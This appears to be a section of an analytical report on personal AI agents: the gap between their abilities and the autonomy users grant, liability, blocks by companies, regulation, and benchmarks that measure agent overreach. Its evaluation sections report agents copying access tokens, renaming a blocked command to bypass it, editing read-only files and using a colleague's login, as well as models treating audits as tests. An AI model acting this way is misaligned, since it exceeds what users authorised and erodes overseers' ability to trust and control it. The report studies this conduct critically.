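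### The "deployment overhang"

Customers and business plans push developers to delegate more. Anthropic makes a different argument, that users give its models less autonomy than the models could handle. It calls this gap a "deployment overhang", and part of its evidence is its own staff's use of Claude Code.

Anthropic sells the product and earns more when customers who pay by usage run agents for longer, so its claim that people are too cautious is also an argument for buying more. That is a reason to examine the claim closely, though it doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic has also published results that don't help its sales, such as the share of overreach that auto mode misses.

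A better objection is that "could handle" has no meaning without a standard for acceptable mistakes. Suppose an agent fails at one task in ten, and a reviewer catches 40% of the failures, about the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment. If a failure costs $50, each review saves $2 on average, and a user who can review a task in two minutes is right to continue. If automatic tests and version control reduce the cost of a failure to $5, a review saves only 20 cents, and the user should probably stop reviewing. The same model therefore has an overhang only in the second case.

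So the claim is plausible for much of programming, where mistakes are easy to find and undo, but that is little evidence of whether people are too cautious with email or money. Anthropic can see how long its agents run and how often people interrupt them, but not how much a mistake harms a particular customer or the customer's friends.

Developers can also close the gap themselves by changing the default. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August, so more people will presumably use it, some without having chosen to. A later rise in autonomy would therefore be poor evidence that users had already wanted more of it.

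### How far has Gwern's prediction held?

Gwern predicted that people would prefer agents to tools unless the agents were considerably worse, and developers are moving in that direction. OpenAI and Meta, with more than a billion users each, are both putting agents at the centre of their plans, and neither presents an assistant that only advises as the finished product. Delegation has gone furthest in coding, where agents work all night and a classifier replaces most human approvals. Gwern's premises also fit coding best, because prompts are frequent and tests can catch many errors.

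Personal assistants have become only partly autonomous. They search, compare and draft without asking, but dots need approval for every purchase and leave password changes to the user. Muse is also supposed to check before consequential actions, although it hasn't always done so. Gwern allowed for this, writing that law and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". That caveat makes the prediction hard to refute, because even if assistants still asked for approval in twenty years, its defenders could say the pressure existed but hadn't yet had its effect.

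For now, Drexler's division describes these products better. People hand over the tactical work and keep the decisions that commit them to something. But Drexler expected this because people would lose little by keeping those decisions, whereas the present limits may owe more to how new the products are. OpenAI chose to require approval for each payment and didn't offer users a less cautious setting.

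The two views will be easier to tell apart once OpenAI lets people approve purchases in advance. A user who sets a grocery limit of $200 a month and lowers it after a bad week has kept the strategic decision, while a user who accepts whatever limit the app suggests and never reviews it has delegated that decision too, even though the setting on the screen is the same.

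## What holds developers back?

When an AI agent makes a bad purchase, a person or a company bears the loss. If little of that loss reaches the developer, the developer has little legal reason to limit what the agent may do. The firmest limits currently come from shops, banks and airlines that refuse to deal with agents at all.

### A ticket for the wrong date

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to Chicago on June 11, and the assistant buys a non-refundable $400 ticket for July 11.

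In the US, the airline probably has a valid contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without human review. Such a program can form a contract even if nobody knew about the purchase or read the terms. The drafters' comments describe the program as a tool and its user as responsible for the results. New York has its own statute, and a federal law of 2000 also recognises contracts that software makes.

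The Act sometimes lets a person cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a company's software and the software gave them no chance to correct it. This protects an individual who types the wrong month, but it's doubtful that it covers an assistant that makes the same mistake. Most airline sites also show the date again before payment, which gives the customer a chance to correct it. Under older contract law, a customer's mistake can undo a sale if the seller knew or should have known about it, but an airline would see nothing unusual in a request to fly on July 11.

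The user's best protection is a US Department of Transportation rule. For flights booked at least seven days ahead, an airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. If the airline offers cancellation and the assistant sends a clear summary straight after buying, the user can get all $400 back, but not if they first look at the ticket in June.

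Disputing the card payment is less promising. US law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but this user authorised the assistant to buy a ticket, and the airline supplied the one it ordered. ChatGPT Wallet's record of the approval would be good evidence that the software failed if the user approved a screen showing June 11, but it would help the other parties instead if the screen showed July 11.

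### What the developer might owe

The user could try to recover the money from the developer, but the terms of service make this difficult. OpenAI's consumer terms have told users to check the output for accuracy and have capped the company's liability at $100 or what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is larger. For a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month, the cap would be $240, less than the price of the ticket. Courts don't enforce every such cap, and European consumer law overrides unfair terms, but few people will go to court over $160.

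Outside the contract, the user could argue that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case, the US judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. This test is similar to the earlier formula for approval prompts, but a court also counts losses to outsiders, which a user choosing settings may ignore.

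Suppose one booking in 1,000 has the wrong date and each mistake costs $400, for an average loss of 40 cents per booking. An automatic date check costs 5 cents per booking and catches 80% of the mistakes, so it saves 32 cents. By Hand's test, the developer should add it. But if the developer pays for only 5% of the mistakes, the check saves the developer 1.6 cents. Fear of lawsuits would then not justify the check, though fear of losing customers might.

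US courts are also reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial and a contract already governs the relationship. Product liability can make even a careful manufacturer pay for a defect, but it mainly covers injuries and damaged property. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that goes on sale after December 9, 2026, and also covers destroyed or corrupted data that isn't for professional use. A European may therefore have a claim under the directive if a defective assistant deletes family photos, but not if it buys the wrong ticket.

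### Companies that refuse to deal with agents

If the flight to Chicago had been on United, the assistant might not have been able to buy the ticket. United (2026) announced on November 11 that it would restrict unauthorised personal AI agents on its site and app and through travel agencies. It cited the risks of unintended purchases, account changes and use of miles, and of sharing passwords. It also noted that a person has to confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives.

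The point about check-in is a good reason for an assistant to pass that question to the traveller, but not for barring it from booking a seat. The concern about unintended purchases applies more directly to booking. But United's policy will keep out assistants that guess dates, and also those that confirm every date with the user, unless United authorises them.

Banks are also restricting outside agents. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank was blocking them from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Other major US banks are restricting them too (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*). Banks risk their own money, because US rules often require them to refund transfers that a customer didn't authorise. It isn't settled how those rules apply when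 a customer gives an agent their password and the agent makes the transfer.

Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, after Meta declined to take Amazon out of the product. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) says Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them, which addresses only the complaint about credentials. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

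The complaint about personalisation suggests a commercial motive. Goswami (2026) notes in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* that retailers like Amazon want to keep shoppers' attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to suggest extra purchases. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle bypasses the adverts and suggestions. Shopify, which has let Muse in, has less to lose because it provides software for other people's shops.

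These bans limit what agents can do, but they don't depend on how safe an agent is. A retailer could lift its ban in return for a share of the fees, and the agent would be as likely to buy the wrong thing as before. Steele reports that OpenAI published a playbook for shops alongside the Wallet, partly to persuade them to give agents access.

Employers can also block agents, but this is easier with some products than others. An administrator can switch off dots for a whole workspace. Columbus found no administrator console in Meta's launch documents for Muse. In a test on a personal account, Muse took nine seconds to write a row into a connected Google spreadsheet. To keep Muse away from its customer list, a company therefore has to set the limit in the service that holds the list, for example by controlling who can create access keys.

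### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon has also tried to stop an agent through the courts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that the assistant wasn't welcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to add a label to its web requests that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and a similar California law.

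Amazon initially won in court. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on March 9 a district judge found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems, and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold and then threw it out on August 4.

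The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to click. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

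This may help Muse and dots less than it helps Comet, because both run on their developers' cloud computers. When Muse opens a shop's website, the request comes from a machine that Meta operates. Ropes & Gray warn that the result could be different if the agent contacts a website directly. Running the agent on a separate machine, which protects users if it is hijacked, might therefore expose the developer to a hacking claim.

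The ruling also moves some of the legal risk from the developer to the user. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which its customers have agreed to. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users. People who don't check a site's terms before sending an assistant there could break a contract without realising it. Amazon seems more likely to close a shopper's account than to sue, but losing an account can hurt someone with years of purchases on it.

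The case isn't over. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint in which, according to Constantin, it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The appeals court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including negligence.

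Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, a data company which won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn profiles wasn't hacking. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

### Proving who authorised what

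Some of these disputes arise because a shop can't tell whose agent it is dealing with or what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the standard systems that websites use for sign-in and permissions, so that an agent carries three digital credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and states what the user has allowed and until when. A cryptographic signature lets the shop detect any alteration.

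For the Chicago trip, the delegation token might allow one flight on June 11 for up to $450. The airline's software could compare the order with the token and refuse to sell a ticket for July 11. This check would work even if the user were asleep and the assistant didn't notice its own mistake.

But a token is less useful when its limits are vague. If it allows "travel, up to $500 a month", the ticket for July 11 is permitted, and the airline now has signed proof that the user authorised it. People will probably prefer broad permissions so that they don't have to write a new one for each trip. South and colleagues want software to turn plain-language instructions into precise permissions that people can inspect, but approval fatigue returns if users accept those permissions without reading them.

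Payment networks already require some of this. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires companies to register their agents before the agents can pay with special tokens. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, requires approved agents to sign their requests so that shops can distinguish them from other automated visitors. Companies must meet these conditions for their agents to pay through the schemes, so the networks can limit agents without waiting for a law.

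Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, but doing so would make Muse easier to block. Perplexity had the same reason not to label its requests. Developers are therefore most likely to identify their agents to shops that promise to let them in, and least likely to do so with the shops that most want the information.

### What official rules require

The EU's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid over-trusting it, override its output, and stop it. EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

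Most personal assistants fall outside Article 14. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring, exam grading, credit scoring, border control and policing, but it doesn't mention booking flights or answering email. An assistant that ranks job applicants for an employer would probably count as high-risk, and the employer would have to assign competent people to oversee it. Someone who uses an assistant for purely personal purposes has no such duty. A separate part of the Act applies to many assistants. It requires developers to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. This would plausibly cover a landlord who gets an email from a tenant's assistant.

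Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly doesn't require anyone to approve individual actions. The main exception is identifying people at a distance, for example by face recognition, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, an agent could work all night if a trained person could monitor and stop it.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, addresses the problems of personal assistants much more directly. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access beforehand, and decide which actions need a person's approval, for example irreversible ones such as payments and deleting data. It also recommends checking whether the people who give approval are still paying attention, but following the framework is voluntary.

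The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and one of its centres is working on how agents should identify themselves and prove their permissions. These standards will be voluntary too, but they could matter in court, because a developer that ignored a well-known standard would find it harder to show it had taken reasonable care.

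### The case for stopping short

Some researchers think developers should limit autonomy even where no law or business partner requires it. In 2025, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. They grade systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model writes and runs new code by itself, beyond limits that people have set.

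"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risks to people grow as they give up control. An inaccurate model that only writes text produces a wrong sentence, but with access to accounts the same inaccuracy can cost money or expose private data. The paper accepts that agents are useful, and argues that people can get much of the benefit from systems that leave some control with a person. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was wrong.

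That example supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. The staff had been trained for the task and had independent evidence to check, whereas a user who approves a ticket in eight seconds usually has only the assistant's summary. Keeping a person involved is much more valuable in the first case, so the argument depends on whether ordinary oversight resembles the staff's.

It also isn't clear which products the proposal would rule out. Muse writes its own connectors, and coding agents run code they have just written, but both do so within limits set by their developers. If those limits count as human control, neither is fully autonomous and the proposal would allow both. If only a person's ongoing control counts, the proposal would rule out agents that already work overnight.

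In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues discuss more powerful systems. They worry that an agent trained to pursue goals may come to protect itself or deceive people because this helps it reach almost any goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. A model of the world would generate theories to explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions. It would answer with probabilities so it could express doubt when several theories fit.

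Karnofsky's tools work out the best plan and leave a person to carry it out, whereas a Scientist AI would only estimate what is true or what would happen. It could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. For example, if the limit for an irreversible purchase is 1%, the guardrail, which gains nothing from the sale, would stop the purchase if it estimated a 30% chance that July 11 was the wrong date.

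One objection is that people could easily turn such a system back into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. The design would therefore still be open to misuse by people who give it bad goals, even though it removes the danger of a system with hidden goals of its own. The guardrail would also have to be accurate in situations that attackers design to confuse it. Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, so it is better treated as a research programme than as an alternative that OpenAI or Meta could adopt today. Developers who held back would also still have to compete with those who didn't.

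Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. This view suits Anthropic's business. In its experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports the view fairly well. But Yan's participants, who had to approve every action of a personal assistant, stopped more than half of its overreach, a substantial benefit.

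The objection is strongest against requiring approval for every action. It is much weaker against a rule that covers only payments, signatures and deletions, because these prompt the user less often and mistakes in them do more harm. Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for approval of every action either, so they and Anthropic disagree less about prompts than about whether developers may build systems that nobody is in a position to control.

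### Which restraints bind now?

A restraint binds if it changes what an agent can do before any harm occurs. Amazon's block on Muse and the Wallet's approval step already do this, though the approval step stops a July ticket only if the user reads the date. An employer's off switch does too, wherever the product has one. Companies chose all of these restraints and can reverse them much faster than a legislature can repeal a law. The blocks can also miss an agent that works through the user's own browser, because it can look a lot like the user.

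Terms of service mostly decide who pays after something goes wrong. A clause that makes the user responsible for checking an assistant's work doesn't make the work easier to check, and if the assistant acts overnight, the user may have no chance to check it until the money is gone. The rules on electronic contracts also hold users responsible for what their software does, with good reason, since an airline couldn't sell tickets online if customers could cancel whenever they blamed their own software.

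Developers face more legal risk from people who never accepted their terms. The sister whose Signal messages Muse read and the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list haven't agreed to a $100 cap or promised to check anything. They would still have to prove a loss the law recognises, which is hard for a lost place in a gym class and easier for an injury. If courts start awarding damages to such people, developers will have a reason to prevent harms their own users don't notice or mind, and they won't be able to pass the cost on by rewriting their terms.

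## How can a choice of authority level be evaluated?

Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether dots should buy small items without asking. It could give a dot 1,000 shopping tasks and count how many it finishes. The count would measure capability well, but two assistants with the same score could differ in most of what a user cares about. One might interrupt its user five times per task, while the other might read private messages to find a delivery address and never interrupt.

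In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models in 24 configurations, each combining a model, a level of reasoning effort and a harness. They found no correlation between how often a configuration finished its tasks and how often it overreached. Three of the models finished about 95% of their tasks. In 19.1% of the 6,327 runs where an agent finished, it also did something the user hadn't authorised.

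### Two settings of one assistant

To choose between two settings, an evaluator can run the same assistant on the same tasks under each. Here are some invented results for 1,000 tasks:

| | Asks before acting | Acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 900 | 930 |
| User's time | 2,000 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Overreaches | 2 | 9 |

On finished tasks alone, the assistant that doesn't ask wins. Now suppose a finished task is worth $10 and the user's time costs $1 a minute. Before counting any harm, the assistant is worth $9,000 − $2,000 = $7,000 with approvals and $9,300 − $300 = $9,000 without them. If an average overreach costs H dollars, approvals pay when

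7,000 − 2H > 9,000 − 9H

which means when H is more than about $286. For someone whose time is worth 25 cents a minute, the threshold falls to about $104.

The average can be misleading when one overreach causes most of the harm. Suppose eight of the nine overreaches cost $20 each and the ninth costs $3,000. Approvals that stop seven of them prevent $3,120 of harm if the expensive one is among the seven, but only $140 if it isn't. An evaluator therefore has to record what each overreach did. H should include losses to friends, landlords and shops as well as to the user.

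Even 1,000 tasks leave a lot of uncertainty. A rough 95% interval for the difference in overreaches is 0.5 to 13.5 per 1,000 tasks, so the true threshold could be anywhere from about $150 to $4,000.

The comparison should also include settings between the extremes. Suppose that under a third setting, the assistant asks only about payments, messages and deletions, and completes 925 tasks with 500 minutes of the user's time and three overreaches. This setting is worth $8,750 before subtracting harm. It is better than acting without asking if an overreach costs more than about $42, while asking about everything is better than this setting only if an overreach costs more than $1,750.

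No public benchmark provides all the numbers needed for this comparison. Some benchmarks measure how much an agent's performance improves when it works with a person. Others measure whether it asks for input at the right time or how often it exceeds its authority.

### Tests of working together

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduces an environment where a person and an agent share a workspace. Either can edit it or send a message without waiting for a turn. The tasks were planning a trip, reviewing earlier research for a paper, and analysing a table of data. In one version a language model played the user, and the researchers gave it preferences that the agent could learn only by asking.

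With these simulated users, agents that collaborated finished less often within the 30-step limit, but tended to do better work when they finished. Whether collaboration gave better results overall depended on the model. Working alone on travel plans, GPT-4o delivered a plan 87.3% of the time, with an average quality of 0.591 out of 1. Its best collaborative version delivered one 73.5% of the time, with an average quality of 0.667. If a missing plan counts as zero, GPT-4o averages 0.52 alone and 0.49 with a user. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet does better with a user, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.57 alone.

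Shao and colleagues then recruited 99 people to work with the GPT-4o version. These sessions always produced a finished result, which people preferred to the autonomous agent's work in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of research reviews. The models are two years old, so these percentages aren't a guide to current products. They also don't account for the time users spent, and people may be partial to a plan they helped to write.

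Microsoft's *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested how much an agent benefits from being able to ask a user for help. The agent, which also ran on GPT-4o, browsed the web to attempt 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. With a simulated user who had extra information about each task, including a human-written plan, it completed 51.9% and asked for help on only 10%.

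The 21.6-point gain took very few interruptions, but the simulated user also gave feedback on the agent's plans and, in 18% of tasks, supplied the final answer when the agent had none. If most of those answers were right, they explain most of the gain. An evaluator would need to score the user's own answers separately to find out how much asking helps.

In a separate study, 12 people tried Magentic-UI. Six of them thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it to ask before paying.

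### Does the assistant ask when it should?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants for six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives. A language model wrote the 3,000 test messages from imaginary users, 500 for each behaviour. Two of the behaviours are closely related to delegation. In one set of messages, the user leaves out something crucial, and a good assistant asks for it. In the other, the user wants the assistant to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer, and a good assistant hands the decision back to them.

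A second model, OpenAI's o3, started each reply at ten points and deducted points for listed faults. The 25 models averaged 24.2% for asking clarifying questions, but the four newest at the time scored between 62% and 81%. On handing back decisions, Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and OpenAI's 26.1%. Scores also varied a lot within OpenAI, where o3 got 48.8% and GPT-4.1 got 3.5%.

Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate some of the replies. The model's scores agreed with the average human rating more closely than individual people's ratings agreed with the average of everyone else's. This partly supports using a model as the judge, but it also means people disagree about which replies respect a user's control. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from trying to maximise the scores. An experienced user, for example, may prefer the assistant to make a good guess than to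 ask another question.

Each of these tests consists of one message and one reply, so an assistant could leave every decision to the user in conversation and still send the email without asking once it has access to a mailbox. Pochampally (2026) found a gap of this kind with *DelegationBench*, a benchmark of 156 short scenarios. Each scenario has a proposed action, and a model can choose to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ten models judged the proposed actions and then were given 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when carrying out tasks than when judging actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of its tasks.

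The two versions differed in several ways, so the reason for the drop isn't clear. In the second, for instance, the model had to come up with the action itself, and the task didn't mention permission. Real errands are like that too, so a developer who tests a model by asking whether it should go ahead with proposed actions could badly overestimate how often the finished product will check with its user.

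DelegationBench also contains 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent either moves an image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that mostly looks for risky words and asks permission when it finds one. The rule agreed with human judges on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The comparison with the models isn't fair, because Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the benchmark, but the rule's results show that a system can score well on agreement with human judges while ignoring whether an action is reversible.

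The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. Irreversible steps, such as permanent deletions, also made them more careful, by varying amounts. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, which is worrying for the friends and colleagues of people who use assistants. However, the study used only 12 pairs for each feature, and only three computer science students judged the scenarios.

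When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to ask, they made the right choice at least 97% of the time. This is encouraging for users who write clear standing rules. However, *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if the prompt lists what an agent may do, the agent only has to match its actions to the list. Users rarely provide such a list, so a test that includes one doesn't measure whether the agent can work out the limits for itself.

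### How often do agents overreach?

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority, which they expanded into 286 tasks. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions would be overreach. The test environment doesn't block those actions, because blocking them would hide whether the agent would have taken them.

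Agents overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, but the harness sometimes did. GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so a buyer can't infer a product's rate from its model alone.

The 19.2% overreach rate that Zhang and colleagues report is useful for comparing systems, but an ordinary user's rate is probably much lower, because the test tasks come from situations where agents had already overreached. The figure therefore doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to go beyond what the user authorised in one of them.

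The benchmark also shows that testing for attacks isn't enough. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, versus 21.6% for the rest. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may have prevented some overreach, but agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways.

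*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) collects some recent examples of overreach that developers describe in their system cards. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a command by renaming the command. Moonshot warns that its Kimi K3 can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous.

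In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that it studied Mythos 5's internal workings and found that the model seemed to recognise such actions as transgressive while taking them. If this is right, teaching the model what users dislike won't be enough to stop it from taking them. Another Anthropic system card lists two dedicated tests of destructive or reckless actions, one of which uses an artificial computer system.

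OpenAI and Anthropic found their examples by monitoring large amounts of internal use, which outsiders can't see. Lim and Neo therefore started from 100 real coding sessions in a public dataset. They cut each session partway through and had a language model simulate the user and the computer from that point, while the model under test acted as the agent. They tested three models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits.

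How often agents overstepped their authority depended far more on the situation than on the model. Agents used a colleague's login in 1% to 6% of audits when their own failed and the colleague's was available. They changed files in 6% to 31% of audits when the user had only asked questions, and they tried to get around the protection on a read-only file in 87% to 94%.

Despite those last figures, the average severity score for the read-only situation was below 2 out of 10. Agents may have mistaken the protection for a fault they needed to fix. Lim and Neo reran these audits with a written rule against editing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped editing them completely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. For someone deciding whether to let Kimi K3 work overnight, this 13% is probably more informative than the original figure, because those agents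 had been told not to edit the files.

### Ratings for whole systems

A regulator or a company may want a rating for a whole product. Feng and colleagues, whose five levels of autonomy run from operator to observer, propose an autonomy certificate. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case" with evidence that the agent acts at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would then run private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would state the highest level at which it may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment.

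A developer who changed any of these would have to renew the certificate. This rule suits a product with a fixed set of tools, but Muse can write its own connectors, so its certificate could lapse in the middle of a task.

The certificate also grades only autonomy, not how much damage the agent could do. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that if a user can enable something dangerous with a simple approval, an agent that waits for the approval may be about as risky as one that doesn't.

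*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including which actions it may take, how many people a failure could affect and whether anyone can undo the results. A single 3 puts the system in the highest of three tiers, so low scores elsewhere can't offset one serious danger. Level 5 autonomy also puts a system in that tier, for which the framework calls for controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

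However, the framework's examples show how much a system's tier depends on the scorer. An agent that makes purchases is in the middle tier, while a system that only gives advice is in the top one. The advisory system scores 3 because it may handle regulated data. The purchasing agent scores 1 for the actions it may take, although the rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". A 3 would put it in the top tier too. According to the framework, scoring is subjective and different users may reach different results.

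The tiers are also too coarse for choosing between two settings. An assistant that keeps long-term memories scores 3 for persistence, which puts it in the top tier whether or not it asks before spending money.

People rating a product from outside depend on what its developer discloses. The 2025 AI Agent Index, in which academic researchers documented 30 leading agents, found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations.

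### How many clean runs are enough?

If an assistant completes n test tasks without overreaching, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true rate of overreach is below about 3/n. If the true rate were 3/n, the chance of n tasks without overreach would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%.

Completing all 286 of Zhang and colleagues' tasks without a failure would only show that the failure rate on similar tasks is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs in total if one fails.

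The number of runs needed depends on how much a mistake can cost. In the earlier example, the chance of a mistake had to be below 1 in 40,000 for an assistant to make a $20,000 transfer without asking. Showing this takes about 120,000 runs without a mistake. For the $50 order, the limit was 1 in 100, and 300 such runs are enough. A spending cap therefore reduces both the possible loss and the testing needed.

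Simulated runs are fairly cheap; at 50 cents each, 30,000 would cost $15,000. If a person had to supervise each run for two minutes, the same test would take 1,000 hours of supervision. Developers can therefore look for agents' rare mistakes much more easily than they can study how people respond to them.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running 286 tasks 105 times each would produce over 30,000 runs and a precise rate for those tasks, but much weaker evidence about other situations.

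### How tests differ from real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer. None of the models in Lim and Neo's 900 audits stated outright that it was in a test, although five seemed unsure. This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers could check only what the models wrote, and Anthropic has found internal signs that its models often treat audits as tests without saying so.

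Starting from a real session seems to make a test more realistic. Lim and Neo had a judging model compare their audits with other real sessions and pick the more realistic of each pair. It picked the audits 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions they continued. When the auditing model had to invent everything, the judging model picked its scenarios only 29% of the time.

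Simulated users also differ from people. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user was always available, never got tired, and refused every proposed overreach. If an agent asked for permission to overreach 20 times, that simulated user would stop all 20, while people who block 60%, as Yan's participants did, would let eight through.

Yan's experiment had the opposite limitation. Its agent followed a script, so the results were about the people rather than any particular model. The real-user sessions in Collaborative Gym combined working agents with real people, but they measured the quality of the work, not overreach. They also suggest that tests with simulated users can underestimate how often agents finish a task. GPT-4o delivered a travel plan in 73.5% of simulated sessions but in all of the real ones, because people stepped in to make sure the work got done.

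A test result from before launch can also go out of date. The developer may replace the model, the user may connect another account, and the assistant's memory fills with private information. Attackers learn which attacks work, and users who read every approval prompt in the first week may stop reading them by the tenth week.

### What monitoring adds

Monitoring shows how often problems occur in real use, which a benchmark made of difficult cases can't. It also reveals behaviour that nobody thought to test for. The renamed command and the copied access tokens were both found through monitoring.

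But a monitor can't detect actions it has no record of, so *Overeager Coding Agents* requires its tests to log every route by which an agent could take a forbidden action. After release, a log of the files and accounts an assistant opened could also reveal snooping that users don't know to report. Such a log is sensitive, so a company has to decide who may read it and how long to keep it. For a model that people run on their own computers, there may be no central log.

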